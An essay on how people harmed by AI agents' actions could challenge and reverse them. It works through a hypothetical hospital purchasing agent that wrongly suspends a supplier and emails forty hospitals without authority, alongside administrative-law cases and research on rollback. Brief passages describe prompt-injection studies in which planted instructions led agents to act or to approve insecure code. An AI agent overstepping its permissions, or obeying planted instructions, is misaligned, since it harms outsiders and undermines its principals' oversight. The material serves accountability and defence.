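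Most of what an AI agent does would fail these conditions. The purchasing agent might make sixty tool calls (single uses of a tool) while dealing with the glove supplier, and most of them would only search, read or draft. An unsent email is tentative, and looking up a supplier changes nobody's position. But suspending the supplier, paying the deposit and sending the emails each affect someone outside the hospital. The hospital couldn't avoid review by calling the suspension provisional and pointing out that the agent rechecks its register every week. The condition about legal consequences is too narrow for agents. The forty emails may do the most damage even though they change no one's legal rights, so a practical effect on an outsider should be enough.

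The reviewer could instead treat the whole task as one act, which would make it obvious that the suspension, the deposit and the emails all rest on the same mistake. But the supplier would have to wait until the agent finished to challenge any of them, and some agents run indefinitely. It seems better to let people challenge each consequential tool call as soon as it happens, and to have the action record link it to other calls that relied on the same finding.

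### When the configuration is at fault

An agent's configuration consists of the model version it runs on and the instructions, tools, permissions and thresholds that its principal or supplier has set. If the purchasing agent matches safety notices to suppliers by name alone, the fault is in the configuration. If that fault wrongly suspends ten firms a year and two of them complain, reviewing each complaint separately clears only those two. The other eight stay suspended, and about ten more will be wrongly suspended next year. Two reviewers will also have done the same investigation.

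American courts resist challenges this broad. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), a conservation group challenged what it called the government's "land withdrawal review program", which covered about 1,250 decisions about public land. The Supreme Court held that the programme was not an agency action and that wholesale reform was up to the agency or Congress. Environmental groups met the same obstacle in *National Wildlife Fed'n v. Caldera*, as summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter. They cited particular permits as examples of widespread unlawfulness that threatened the Florida panther, but the court said it had no jurisdiction to grant "programmatic relief". Even a written policy can be hard to challenge early. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that the second *Bennett* condition seems to stop courts from reviewing an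 agency's non-binding rules until the agency enforces them against someone.

These limits suit officials better than agents. Each of the 1,250 land decisions rested on different facts, and "program" was mostly a label for the collection. By contrast, a reviewer can open and read an agent's configuration, which somebody approved on a particular date and which applies to every supplier on the register. Haim asks a related question, whether government algorithms bind the officials who use them. A binding algorithm looks more like a rule that the agency should have published for comment, while a non-binding one looks more like internal guidance. The same distinction applies within an agent. If the hospital's software only compares names, the agent has no choice. If the agent is instructed to "check the supplier's identity carefully", the model has some room to do this well or badly, so one bad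 match is weaker evidence that the instructions are wrong.

English courts have reviewed something close to a configuration. Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit for people of working age, is calculated automatically from the wages a claimant receives in each monthly period. Four single mothers had paydays near the boundary between two periods. When a weekend or bank holiday made a payday earlier, the system counted two salaries in one period and none in the next, so their benefit rose and fell. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally by failing to correct this. Correcting the women's individual payments would not have helped for long, because the error would have recurred the next time a payday moved across the boundary.

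*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) assigns local changes to appeals and global changes to audits. Since one appeal can expose a systemic fault, the hospital should have to determine whether the configuration caused the error whenever a complaint succeeds. If it did, the hospital should also have to search its action records for other firms in the same position. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly calls for an impartial second look with published timelines and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

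A reviewer who changes a rule affects people who aren't part of the complaint. For example, if the agent had to match every detail exactly, it might miss an unsafe firm that trades under two slightly different names. The reviewer should usually tell the hospital what is wrong with the rule and let it design the replacement, then check the replacement against past notices.

### Going to the principal first

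Courts often require people to use an agency's own complaints procedure before they sue, a rule lawyers call exhaustion of remedies. The peat companies first appealed to a divisional commander of the Army Corps, who sent the case back for more fact-finding. They went to court only after the Corps reached the same conclusion again. The rule lets the agency correct its own mistakes without the expense of a lawsuit, and it produces a fuller record if the dispute continues.

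This makes sense for AI agents too, since the hospital can lift the suspension in a minute. But an organisation could use the requirement to wear complainants down. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that claimants under the APA have to appeal within the agency only if a statute requires it, or if an agency rule requires it and the decision has no effect in the meantime. By analogy, a hospital that insists on hearing the complaint first should lift the suspension while it does so. It might reasonably refuse if the gloves might be unsafe, but then the supplier should be free to take its complaint elsewhere at once.

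*McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992) describes three situations in which courts may excuse someone from exhausting internal remedies. Delay may cause undue harm, the agency may lack the power to grant effective relief, or the agency may be biased or have prejudged the case. All three could arise here. The supplier could lose its other customers while it waits, the hospital can't undo the effect of an email already sent to forty other hospitals, and the agent that made the mistake may also be the one handling complaints.

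An alternative route also has to be realistic. In *Hawkes*, the Corps argued that the companies could mine without a permit and defend themselves if prosecuted, or apply for a permit and sue if they didn't like the result. The Court held that neither option was adequate. The first risked civil penalties of up to $37,500 a day. For the second, the Court cited a study in which the average applicant for this type of permit spent 788 days and $271,596. A hospital that told the glove supplier to bid again next year would be offering a similar alternative.

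### Reasons given at the time

A reviewer also has to decide which justifications the hospital may rely on. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it refused to let the managers convert these shares into stock in the new company as other shareholders could. Its stated reason was that judges had already established a duty that prohibited such purchases. The Court found no such duty in the earlier cases.

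The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway. The Court refused to consider this argument because it could judge the order only on the grounds that the record showed the SEC had used. In an appeal from a lower court, by contrast, a higher court can uphold a correct result that was reached for a bad reason. Courts also regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, as Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. The Court treated agencies differently because Congress had given the policy judgement to the SEC, and judges who supplied a better reason themselves would be making that judgement in the SEC's place.

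After the first *Chenery* decision, the SEC rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. Critics can fairly ask what the managers gained from four more years of litigation.

The rule has a more practical use with AI agents, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything within seconds. Suppose the hospital learns that the glove supplier never failed a safety check. It could ask a model to search two years of invoices for other grounds, and the model might find three late deliveries. Under the *Chenery* rule, the hospital can't use those deliveries to defend the original suspension. It can still suspend the supplier for lateness, but that is a new decision with its own date, notice and right of reply. The new decision also doesn't excuse the hospital for having told forty others about a failed safety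 check.

### What the action record has to hold

The *Chenery* rule works only if there is a reliable account of the grounds for a decision. An agent can write its own explanation, but *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) points out that a model's stated reasoning may not show what caused its action. Reviewers would have to rely mainly on things other people can check: what information the agent had, what it was authorized to do, and what effects its action had.

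For the glove supplier, this is enough. The record would contain the safety notice with the failed company's registration number, the register entry with the supplier's number, and the rule that allows suspension after a failed check. Anyone who compares the two numbers can see the mistake. More generally, Dignum and colleagues distinguish explanations from justifications. Saying that the system considered an applicant's age may explain why a loan was refused, but it doesn't show that the law and the lender's policy allow this. Their approach treats both the algorithm and the organisation that uses it as a black box, and lets a person contest the inputs, the output or the algorithm's general conduct, for example by showing that an identical applicant got a loan.

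Checkable facts are less useful when an agent had several acceptable options. Suppose five approved firms could have replaced the glove supplier, and the agent chose the second most expensive. Its inputs, authority and effects may all be in order even though it chose the firm for an improper reason, such as a line of promotional text on the firm's website. A reviewer can investigate this by running the agent repeatedly with and without the text. If it chose that firm in 18 of 20 runs with the text and 4 of 20 without it, the text was probably responsible. Reviewers can't rerun a human official's decision this way. However, the test requires the original model and settings, and a vendor may have retired the model by the time anyone complains.

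The record should therefore include:

- the tool call itself, with its time, its identifier and the exact message, payment or change
- the instruction and permission that authorised it, and the name of anyone who approved it
- the documents the agent used, as they stood at the time
- the model version, settings and configuration
- the ground for the action, stated before the action took effect
- everyone the action reached, and any later actions that relied on it

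The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of this afterwards. The stated ground may be inaccurate, but it is worth keeping because it commits the hospital to a claim that the supplier can test.

Courts have not always let claimants see this kind of material. *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025) describes *Haghshenas*, a 2023 Canadian case in which an immigration officer refused a work permit with the help of software called Chinook. The applicant wanted to know how the officer had used it. The court said the use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. Falco expects a similar request to succeed eventually. The court's reasoning would not cover the purchasing agent anyway, since no officer decided to suspend the glove supplier. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) lists three obstacles to reviewing automated decisions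 in Britain: a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation, and reviewers' limited technical expertise. A good action record would help with the first and, if written in plain language, with the last.

### Four tests for the same mistake

Courts and tribunals apply several tests to a decision, which can pass some and fail others. Suppose the hospital's instructions let the agent suspend suppliers that have failed a safety check and pay deposits up to a set limit, but include nothing about warning other hospitals. The table shows how four tests apply to the suspension (A), the deposit (B) and the emails (C).

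| Test | A: suspension | B: deposit | C: emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have authority? | Probably | Yes, if within the limit | No |
| Did it rely on an error of fact? | Yes | Yes, indirectly | Yes |
| Was its choice arbitrary? | Yes, because it ignored the registration numbers | Probably not | Yes |
| What would a fresh decision be? | Lift the suspension | Depends on the hospital's need for gloves | Send no warning |

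**Authority.** The emails fail this test because nobody had authorised the agent to send warnings. They would fail even if the glove supplier's products really were dangerous. A hospital manager might well have decided to send a warning in that case, so an unauthorised action isn't necessarily a bad one. The suspension is harder to classify. If the agent may suspend any supplier that "has failed" a check, it arguably had no authority to suspend a firm that hadn't. If it may suspend any supplier it "finds" to have failed, it had authority but used it badly. English courts make the same distinction. In a 2009 case about Croydon Council, the UK Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether a young asylum seeker is a child, because the council's duty to house him depended on whether he was a child, not on whether the council thought he was.

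**Error of fact.** English judges were long reluctant to set decisions aside for factual mistakes. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), the Court of Appeal allowed it if the mistake concerned an existing fact that is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the claimant wasn't responsible for it, and it played a material part in the decision. The glove supplier's case meets all these requirements. The decision to pay the deposit could also be set aside, because it rested on the false assumption that the hospital had lost a supplier and needed a replacement. The test wouldn't help with a disputed judgement, such as whether the supplier's gloves tear too easily.

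**Arbitrary choice.** *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is the standard American authority on arbitrary decisions. A federal agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then cancelled the requirement because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. A decision can be arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is wildly implausible. The purchasing agent ignored registration numbers it had, which makes the suspension and the emails arbitrary. The deposit would probably survive review, because ordering from someone else was sensible with a supplier suspended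 and gloves running low.

**Fresh decision on the merits.** A reviewer who decides the merits afresh can reach a different result on the deposit, even though the deposit was based on a mistake. If the hospital is short of gloves anyway, the reviewer might let the new order stand, which would also spare the replacement firm a cancellation.

Judges defer to agencies partly because legislatures gave the agencies the decision and partly because the agencies know more about the subject. Neither reason supports deferring to the purchasing agent, since no legislature gave it the decision and it knows less about gloves than the supplier does. The hospital has a better claim to deference, because outsiders shouldn't be able to make a tribunal choose the hospital's suppliers. A workable rule would be for the reviewer to decide factual claims about a named party afresh, but to review a commercial choice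 only for whether the agent had authority and acted rationally.

### Can a model review its own actions?

The easiest reviewer to arrange is the agent itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models judge an action differently when it appears to be their own. In one experiment, models wrote corrections to software and rated the same corrections from 0 to 10, either in the conversation where they had written them or in a new one where the correction appeared in a user's message. The researchers also tested which corrections worked.

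Accuracy here is the probability that a working correction receives a higher rating than a faulty one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 0.99 when the model rated the correction in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the correction in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did both in one turn. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading a malicious instruction planted in the files. Merely telling a model that it was the author had little effect, and giving it more time to reason did not consistently help.

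The tasks were artificial, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, the experiments give the hospital a good reason not to let the agent answer complaints in the session in which it acted. A new session that sees only the action record and the complaint should be more accurate.

The related claim that models prefer their own answers to those of other models now looks weaker. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier studies often measured how models judged answers to questions they had got wrong. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to misjudge other people's solutions. The researchers therefore replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one and compared how often the model voted for each. Across 16 models and nine datasets, only 51% of the earlier findings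 remained statistically significant. One Llama model had chosen its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, but this was only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose another model's. Poor judgment on questions a model can't solve doesn't explain the results of Khullar and colleagues, who kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared.

### Would a different model do better?

A second model may miss the first one's mistakes because it would make them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when different companies had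 made them.

A correlation of 0.21 sounds small, but it matters a great deal for appeals. Suppose the agent and the reviewing model are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would miss 10% of the agent's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong in 2.9% of all cases, so the reviewer misses 29% of the agent's mistakes. (The calculation treats the agent as if it were another judge, which is only an approximation.)

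A different kind of software may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems built for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such system. The hospital would gain more by giving the reviewer new information, such as the supplier's registration certificate, than by buying a second model and showing it the same notice.

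There is also some reason to avoid using the developer's own models to review complaints about the developer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models overwhelmingly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. Word association is very different from deciding a case, so this is only weak evidence that the models would be biased as reviewers.

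### Do human reviewers do better?

Human reviewers have problems too, including a lack of time. Worledge and colleagues studied default judgments in Los Angeles, which courts grant when someone sued over a debt doesn't respond. Court attorneys spent about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, reduced the amount in 10%, and required the creditor to amend its papers before granting judgment in 32%. The reviewers had full power to refuse, but they had little time and usually no opponent to point out errors.

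Another worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made an identification on their own, then received AI advice and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point at a rate of 3.9%. These rates are low, but a reviewer who sees the agent's conclusion before forming a view might be easier to sway, which the experiment didn't test.

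Evidence from courts is more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use automated risk assessments, concludes that the tools have at most a very modest effect and finds no sign of over-reliance. One study it cites found that their influence declined over time. The two bodies of evidence don't necessarily conflict, since judges are experienced and have to answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A hospital clerk who closes two hundred complaints a day is probably more like the attorneys in Los Angeles than like a judge.

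A human reviewer can also work with a machine. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the passages in the original documents that it relied on. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those who used it were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The students had more time than court staff do, so the benefit could be larger in a real court, although the trial doesn't show this.

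### Automated review first, or a human?

The best argument for starting with automated review is that many complaints would otherwise get no serious attention. Software can compare every registration number on the day a complaint arrives, at almost no cost, and then look for other suppliers with the same problem. A small firm with a minor complaint may prefer a quick automated answer to a careful human one that takes four months.

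Accuracy is not the only reason to use a human reviewer. Someone has to be able to depart from the configuration when it is wrong, and an automated reviewer usually works within rules set by the same organisation. Abiri also points to research showing that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions if they get a fair hearing and reasons they can understand. European data protection regulators say that meaningful oversight requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that oversight is first a problem of organisational design and only then of screen design, which fits the experience in Los Angeles.

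A sensible compromise would let software grant a complaint but never reject one. If the registration numbers differ, the software could lift the suspension immediately, and if it can't find an error, it would pass the complaint to a person. This makes mistakes that the models share less dangerous, because a person can still correct what the software misses. Safety cases need an exception. A dishonest supplier could submit a forged certificate, so a person should confirm the software's decision before potentially unsafe gloves return to the wards.

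The person who takes over should read the original notice and the supplier's evidence, and write down a provisional view before seeing the software's conclusion. The hospital could also send the same person a random sample of automatically granted complaints without revealing the result. Even if the person and the software agree on nearly all of them, the hospital should plant a few cases with known errors, because both could be making the same mistake.

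## What can be undone after a successful challenge?

Suppose the reviewer agrees with the glove supplier six weeks after the suspension. By then the hospital has bought gloves from the replacement firm. Buyers at the forty other hospitals have read that the supplier failed a safety check, and some of those hospitals may have stopped ordering from it. Courts and software engineers both have established ways to reverse a mistake, but they have the most trouble when other people have already acted on it.

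### What courts do with an unlawful decision

A court that finds a decision unlawful normally sets it aside, which cancels it. Section 706 of the APA directs American courts to do this, and English courts do it with a quashing order. The law then usually treats the decision as if it had never had any effect. If the hospital merely lifts the glove supplier's suspension, the supplier still has a suspension in its history and may have to disclose it on tender forms. If the reviewer sets the suspension aside, the supplier should be able to state on those forms that it has none.

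Cancelling a decision doesn't always settle the matter. The glove supplier was on the register before, so it goes back on. But if the agent had rejected a new firm's application to join, cancelling the rejection would leave the application unanswered. A court would send such a case back to the agency for a new decision, a step American lawyers call a remand.

American courts sometimes send an agency's decision back for reconsideration but leave it in force in the meantime. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), in which a uranium processor challenged the annual fees it had to pay the commission. The commission had exempted universities, partly because they couldn't pass the cost on to customers, but refused to consider the same argument from the company. The court found this explanation inadequate. It then weighed how much the flaw cast doubt on the commission's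 choice against how disruptive it would be to cancel fees that might later be reinstated. The commission might well be able to justify the fees, and if the court cancelled them, the commission would have to refund the money and probably couldn't collect it again. The court therefore let the fees stand while the commission reconsidered.

Under this test, the reviewer should set aside the glove supplier's suspension, because the agent certainly suspended the wrong firm and correcting a register disrupts almost nobody. The answer might be different if the agent had suspended the right firm without letting it reply, since that firm's gloves might be unsafe.

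Some judges think this remedy is unlawful. Judge Raymond Randolph argued in *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994) that courts must set unlawful action aside because section 706 says they "shall". Another objection is that an agency that keeps its decision has little reason to hurry. To limit delay, the hospital's register could automatically lift a suspension unless someone makes a fresh decision within, say, fourteen days.

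In *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002), the court left a programme in place because it could see no way to reverse it. The US Department of Agriculture had offered sugar beet farmers government-owned sugar if they ploughed their crops under, and had skipped the public comment that the APA required. The court said it would normally have cancelled the programme, but it had earlier refused to halt it while the case went on, and the farmers had since destroyed the crops. "The egg has been scrambled", the court wrote. It sent the matter back to the department without cancelling the programme, so the cane growers won little beyond a ruling that the department had broken the law.

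Section 29A of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has given English courts similar flexibility since 2022. A judge can delay a quashing order or limit its effect on the past. The judge must consider, among other things, the interests of people who have relied on the unlawful decision.

Recovering money requires a separate remedy, restitution, which makes someone who has received a benefit without a legal basis give it back. In *Woolwich* (1992), the House of Lords held that a taxpayer who has paid an unlawful tax demand can recover the money as of right. Public law rarely provides damages, which compensate for what the claimant lost rather than return what the defendant received. The APA permits claims only for "relief other than money damages", and an English court won't award damages for an unlawful decision unless the claimant has a separate ground, such as breach of contract or negligence. Anyone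 designing appeals for AI agents would therefore have to take the rules on compensation mostly from private law.

### Refunding an unlawful tariff

The refunds of US emergency tariffs show what restitution involves when one unlawful decision affects hundreds of thousands of firms. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every US trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. The Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court, later ordered refunds. Braumiller Law Group's *CAPE Phase 3 Set For October 6 After Data-Validation Delay* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court had not ordered them.

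The customs agency estimated that it had collected about $166 billion on 53 million customs entries by roughly 330,000 importers, according to Mondaq's *Relief In Sight*. It opened an online refund system in April and had returned about $126 billion, including interest, by early October. By 5 November, the agency had accepted claims worth $138.3 billion and certified $128.4 billion of them to the Treasury for payment, according to a customs filing cited in *Zollrückerstattung* (2026). The certified amount included $737 million that could not be paid until importers provided their bank details.

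This is fast for a reversal of this size, and it was possible because customs had a record of each payment and who made it. The remaining money is harder to return. The agency calculates the final duty some months after goods arrive, and the figure becomes fixed after a further period. The government maintained that it had no power to change a fixed duty without a court order. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* reports that a judge issued that order in July for the importers in about 3,700 pending cases. The government argues on appeal that the court can't order refunds for importers that never sued. The appeal doesn't defend the tariffs themselves, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*.

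On 8 October the trade court allowed a class action for the importers left out. It estimated that the Treasury could otherwise keep roughly $30 billion. *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the class's lawyers asked on 10 November for an order refunding every member, and that the government had until 9 December to respond. The unpaid include small businesses that made errors in their submissions, couldn't afford lawyers, or had imported through another company. *Trade Court Says Tariff Refund Class Pauses Claims Deadline* (Moroses, 2026) reports that the class action pauses the deadline for their claims, so they probably won't run out of time.

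If an AI agent's principal reinstates only the suppliers that complain, it could end up with the same backlog, and the firms with the fewest resources would stay suspended longest.

Even a complete refund would go to the importer of record, the business legally responsible for the duty, and not to shoppers who paid higher prices. James (2026), in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study estimating that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase passed through to consumer prices. Shoppers had filed more than 100 proposed class actions by late July, but a trade lawyer quoted by Lake (2026), in *'Businesses hate chaos'*, thinks they have little legal claim unless the terms of sale promised them a refund. TJX, which owns the clothing chain T.J. Maxx, has set aside $167 million of its $463 million refund for staff bonuses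 and incentive pay.

WPTV's *Paid tariffs on overseas purchases?* (2026) reports that people who paid a tariff on goods from abroad through FedEx or UPS could get it back. The shipper knows how much tariff it billed each customer, whereas nobody recorded how much of the price of a shirt in a shop was tariff.

After the Supreme Court struck down a tax on food processors in 1936, Congress allowed refunds only to processors that could prove they had borne the tax themselves rather than passing it on. This stopped firms from collecting twice, but shoppers got nothing, and the government kept the money that no processor could claim.

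The harm from an agent's action spreads in a similar way. If the glove supplier loses orders because of the forty emails and cuts its packers' hours, the packers are worse off too. They won't appear in any action record, and a payment to the supplier may never reach them.

### Rollback and compensating actions

Databases have a much more exact form of reversal. A database groups related changes into a transaction, and it can restore all the old values until the transaction commits, which makes the changes permanent. This is the strictest form of rollback, but it is rarely available to someone who appeals, because the agent's changes will have committed long before. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents edit a database. The tool committed each change before it reported back, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. Undoing a committed change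 requires a backup, a version history or a new action.

In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a systematic way to offset completed actions with new ones. Database transactions that run for hours or days would normally lock the data they use, making everyone else wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn, and writing a compensating transaction for each, so that C1 offsets T1, C2 offsets T2, and so on. The system then guarantees that either all the steps finish, or it stops after some step Tj and runs the compensations in reverse order, from Cj back to C1.

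For the purchasing agent, the steps and compensations would be:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Suspend the glove supplier | Reinstate it |
| Pay a deposit to the replacement firm | Cancel the order and ask for a refund |
| Email forty hospitals about the failed check | Email the same hospitals a correction |

The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. Here the hospital could run all three compensations at once, but it should probably send the correction first because the emails do more damage each day.

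A saga's weakness is that other people can see each step as soon as it finishes, and compensation doesn't erase what they did in the meantime. The final state may also differ from the original one. For example, if the replacement firm keeps a cancellation fee, the hospital has less money than it started with.

Researchers have since adapted the method to AI agents. SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), coordinates several language-model agents that plan a task together. It records what each step did, what the step depended on and how to compensate for it, so if a step fails, the system can find the others that relied on it. The tests used planning problems, where mistakes are easier to undo than they are with live suppliers and bank accounts.

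STRATUS, a 2025 system for repairing faults in cloud computing services, goes further and lets its agents use only commands that have a known way to undo them. After each attempted repair, it checks the health of the service, and if that has got worse, it undoes the commands in reverse order and tries something else. Its developers report that it solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. An operator who owns the whole service can work like this, but the purchasing agent couldn't, because a rule against irreversible commands would stop it from sending any emails.

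Sun, Wang and Li (2026) take a related approach in *Agentic Transaction*. They treat a whole sequence of model calls, tool calls and external actions as one unit, whose effects become visible only once the required checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for whatever it can. They tested the idea on a data-analysis agent that mostly changes files in its own workspace, and they acknowledge that the guarantee is hard to keep when external services don't support transactions.

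Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and describes rollback as the rarest capability in the life cycle of that information. The surveyed research focuses more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to correct or withdraw it. After a successful appeal, the hospital might reinstate the glove supplier while the agent's memory still contains a note that the firm failed a safety check. The agent could then suspend the supplier again the following week, based on a finding that the reviewer had already rejected.

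Restoring the agent therefore does not reverse its effects on the world, and doing only that can make things worse. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Payment services usually prevent duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. But a restored agent writes a new request, and its key may not match the original. If the hospital resets its purchasing agent to the morning of the mistake, the agent could pay the replacement firm a second deposit.

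Wang and colleagues also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. One model made all these judgements, so the numbers are approximate, but they suggest that a reset often won't help unless someone also changes whatever caused the mistake.

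### Five classes of reversibility

To plan a remedy, people first need to know what kind of action the agent took. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tool calls into five classes by what recovery would require if the call succeeded as requested.

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within a stated boundary | Act freely |
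| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects | Ask every time |
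| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without authorisation |

A call belongs to the class of its most serious effect, and one that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

The exact restoration that R1 requires is possible only under three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log might meet only the first condition. The third condition will not hold in most successful appeals by outsiders, because an outsider who complains has usually noticed the action or felt its effects.

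Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the remaining 203, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible and 31 restorable. These are counts of tools, not actions, and agents may call some tools thousands of times and others never. The ratings are also drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance.

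The protocol already lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own ratings for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. The labels cannot show that a refund or similar action could offset a mistake, so they differed from the ratings for every compensable tool in the comparison.

A check of the ratings produced weak agreement. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, and 75 of his ratings matched the draft. He gave 67 tools a more serious class and only 6 a less serious one. He agreed with 30 of the 34 draft ratings of "irreversible" but only one of the 31 ratings of "restorable", which means that an action can be reversed exactly. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Still, on this evidence, a rating of "irreversible"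 is much more likely to be confirmed on review than a rating of "restorable".

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, all from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see which actions their software would have paused for approval based on the classes. In 29 runs, a planted malicious instruction had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The software would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, while a simple rule that asks before every change would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the software would have asked 1,904 times, only slightly more than the simple rule's 1,895.

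The 11 extra cases all depend on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak. The address an agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site, and nobody can retrieve the data afterwards. When the researchers treated such requests as ordinary reading, their software did no better than the simple rule. The replay couldn't show whether a person would have refused the actions, so it doesn't measure how much harm the system would prevent.

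### When someone has built on the mistake

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the later work in all eight cases. Another method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work whenever the two were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

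Other tools had the same problem. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but it returned the database to exactly its original state, so the recovery would have passed a check that only compared the database before the agent's action and after the recovery. In a test with Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, a colleague saved a new version after the agent's. The command to undo the latest change then removed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place.

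The hospital could easily make this mistake if a technician restored the register from the backup made just before the suspension. That would reinstate the glove supplier, but it would also erase the changes staff made during the six-week suspension, when they approved the replacement firm, updated another supplier's bank details and added two new companies. The software should instead change only the supplier's status, and only if the status is still the one the agent set. If a manager has meanwhile suspended the supplier for late deliveries, that suspension should stay in place.

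Courts have dealt with the same difficulty for much longer. If a court orders the sale of a debtor's house and a higher court later reverses the judgment, an innocent buyer traditionally keeps the house and the former owner recovers its value from the creditor. English law also has a defence called change of position, which the House of Lords recognised in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). Someone who receives money by mistake and in good faith spends it in a way they otherwise wouldn't have may not have to repay all of it.

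Like the careful file restoration, these rules remove the effects of the mistake where they can without damaging what others have done since. But the software only detects that two changes overlap. A court also considers whether the later person acted in good faith, and can order someone else to compensate the party that loses out. Suppose the replacement firm knew about the mistaken identity and rushed to sign a long contract before anyone noticed. A court might well set that contract aside, although a file comparison would preserve it like any other later change.

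If any later reliance blocked a reversal, an organisation could make its agents' mistakes permanent by acting on them quickly. The hospital might sign a three-year contract with the replacement firm and then tell the reviewer it had no room left for the glove supplier. Protection should therefore cover outsiders who didn't know of the problem, but not the hospital, which made the mistake and should pay for its own later steps, including any fee for ending the contract early.

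### An agent's claim that nothing can be done

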